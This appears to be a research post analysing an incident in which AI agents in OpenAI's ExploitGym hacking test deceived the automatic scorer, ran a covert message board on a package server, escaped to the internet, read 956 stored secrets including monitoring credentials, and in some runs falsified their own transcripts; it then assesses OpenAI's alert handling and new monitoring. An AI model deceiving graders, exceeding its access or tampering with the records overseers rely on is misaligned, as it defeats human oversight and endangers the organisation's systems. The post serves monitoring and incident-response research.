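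OpenAI also had plenty of evidence that triggered no alert. It kept the agents' written reasoning, in which they explicitly discussed their attempts to deceive the scorer. But the company had mainly monitored the reasoning of coding agents used by its own staff, and its current system for research workloads was not running at the time. The message board should also have stood out, because agents normally use a package server to install software, and 70,000 messages and files in about five days would depart from almost any baseline.

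The clearest failure to respond came after the June 27 alert. Staff investigated the network scan and correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the test didn't need to stop. The detector had worked, so a more sensitive one would not have helped.

OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. One possible reason is that scanning a network looks ordinary in a test of hacking ability, even when the agents scan the wrong network. Also, more than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

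OpenAI responded much more strongly on July 5, but its measures targeted the server and did not change what the agents were trying to do. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on July 7. Early the next day, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

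Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on July 19, more than five hours after the final alert at 12:03. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

### Could the agents falsify the evidence?

The incident also provided evidence about how far a monitor can trust an agent's trace. Some agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them to check for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified the record to show a different command from the one they had run. All the cases they saw were small in scale.

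OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two reports' findings might be compatible if the monitors use a separate record, but the reports don't settle the question. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

Gateway or operating-system records can expose a false transcript, but these agents had gained administrator access to the package server, so its logs alone would have been a poor check on their transcripts.

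### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have worked?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors check the model's reasoning, tool actions and sequence of activity for signs of cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security.

The company also changed what happens after an alert:

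- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building tools to stop all tests of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

Under the new pausing rule, staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. A pause also causes fairly little disruption here, because a test can usually wait more easily than a customer's work.

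OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments with auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model checks risky tool calls. It found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

These claims are plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But they concern monitors applied to an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims, because OpenAI's report and planned remedies were outside the scope of their investigation. The monitors might also do worse with models whose reasoning is a less reliable signal, such as GPT-6 Astra.

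OpenAI gives no false-positive rate either. If a monitor wrongly paged staff for 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, and each page took the full 30 minutes to resolve, staff would spend 100 hours on false alarms.

A monitor could first check long runs on unsolved tasks, where misconduct seems to be more common. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. This pattern comes from a single incident, so the monitor should still check other runs.

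### Why incidents don't give a detection rate

To calculate a detection rate, or recall, we need the total number of attacks, including those nobody noticed. Public incident reports omit undetected intrusions, so the share of reported incidents that monitoring caught is not a detection rate.

In a hypothetical example, agents carry out 100 intrusions. Monitoring catches 30, outsiders discover another 10, and 60 remain unknown. If companies disclose half of each group of known cases, the public record will contain 15 caught by monitoring and 5 found by outsiders. Based on that record, monitoring appears to catch 75% of intrusions, although its true recall is 30%.

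Even the Hugging Face case could be counted as one success, one failure or both, because Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, while OpenAI's missed it and later caught something related. The count also depends on how late a detection can come and still qualify. An alert on July 13 limited the theft, but the one on July 19 came after it was over.

Neither company has published how many false alarms its staff handled in the same weeks, so we can't calculate the precision of their alerts. If earlier scans during hacking tests had nearly always been harmless, the decision on June 27 would look less careless than it does in hindsight.

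The numbers also don't apply to ordinary agents, because the agents in this test had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products and an unusual incentive to cheat. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for Codex, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level.

Better investigations could still make incidents more informative. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. If investigators knew which monitors were running, they could at least tell whether a detector had failed or had not been turned on.

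OpenAI could also run its new monitors on all the recorded test runs, including those in which agents behaved well. That would give a recall and a false-positive rate for real misconduct, which the synthetic benchmarks can't provide. But the 700 attacking agents would not count as 700 independent examples, since they shared a message board, a target and often the same methods. A monitor that recognised messages from the board might flag nearly all 700 agents and still miss one working alone.
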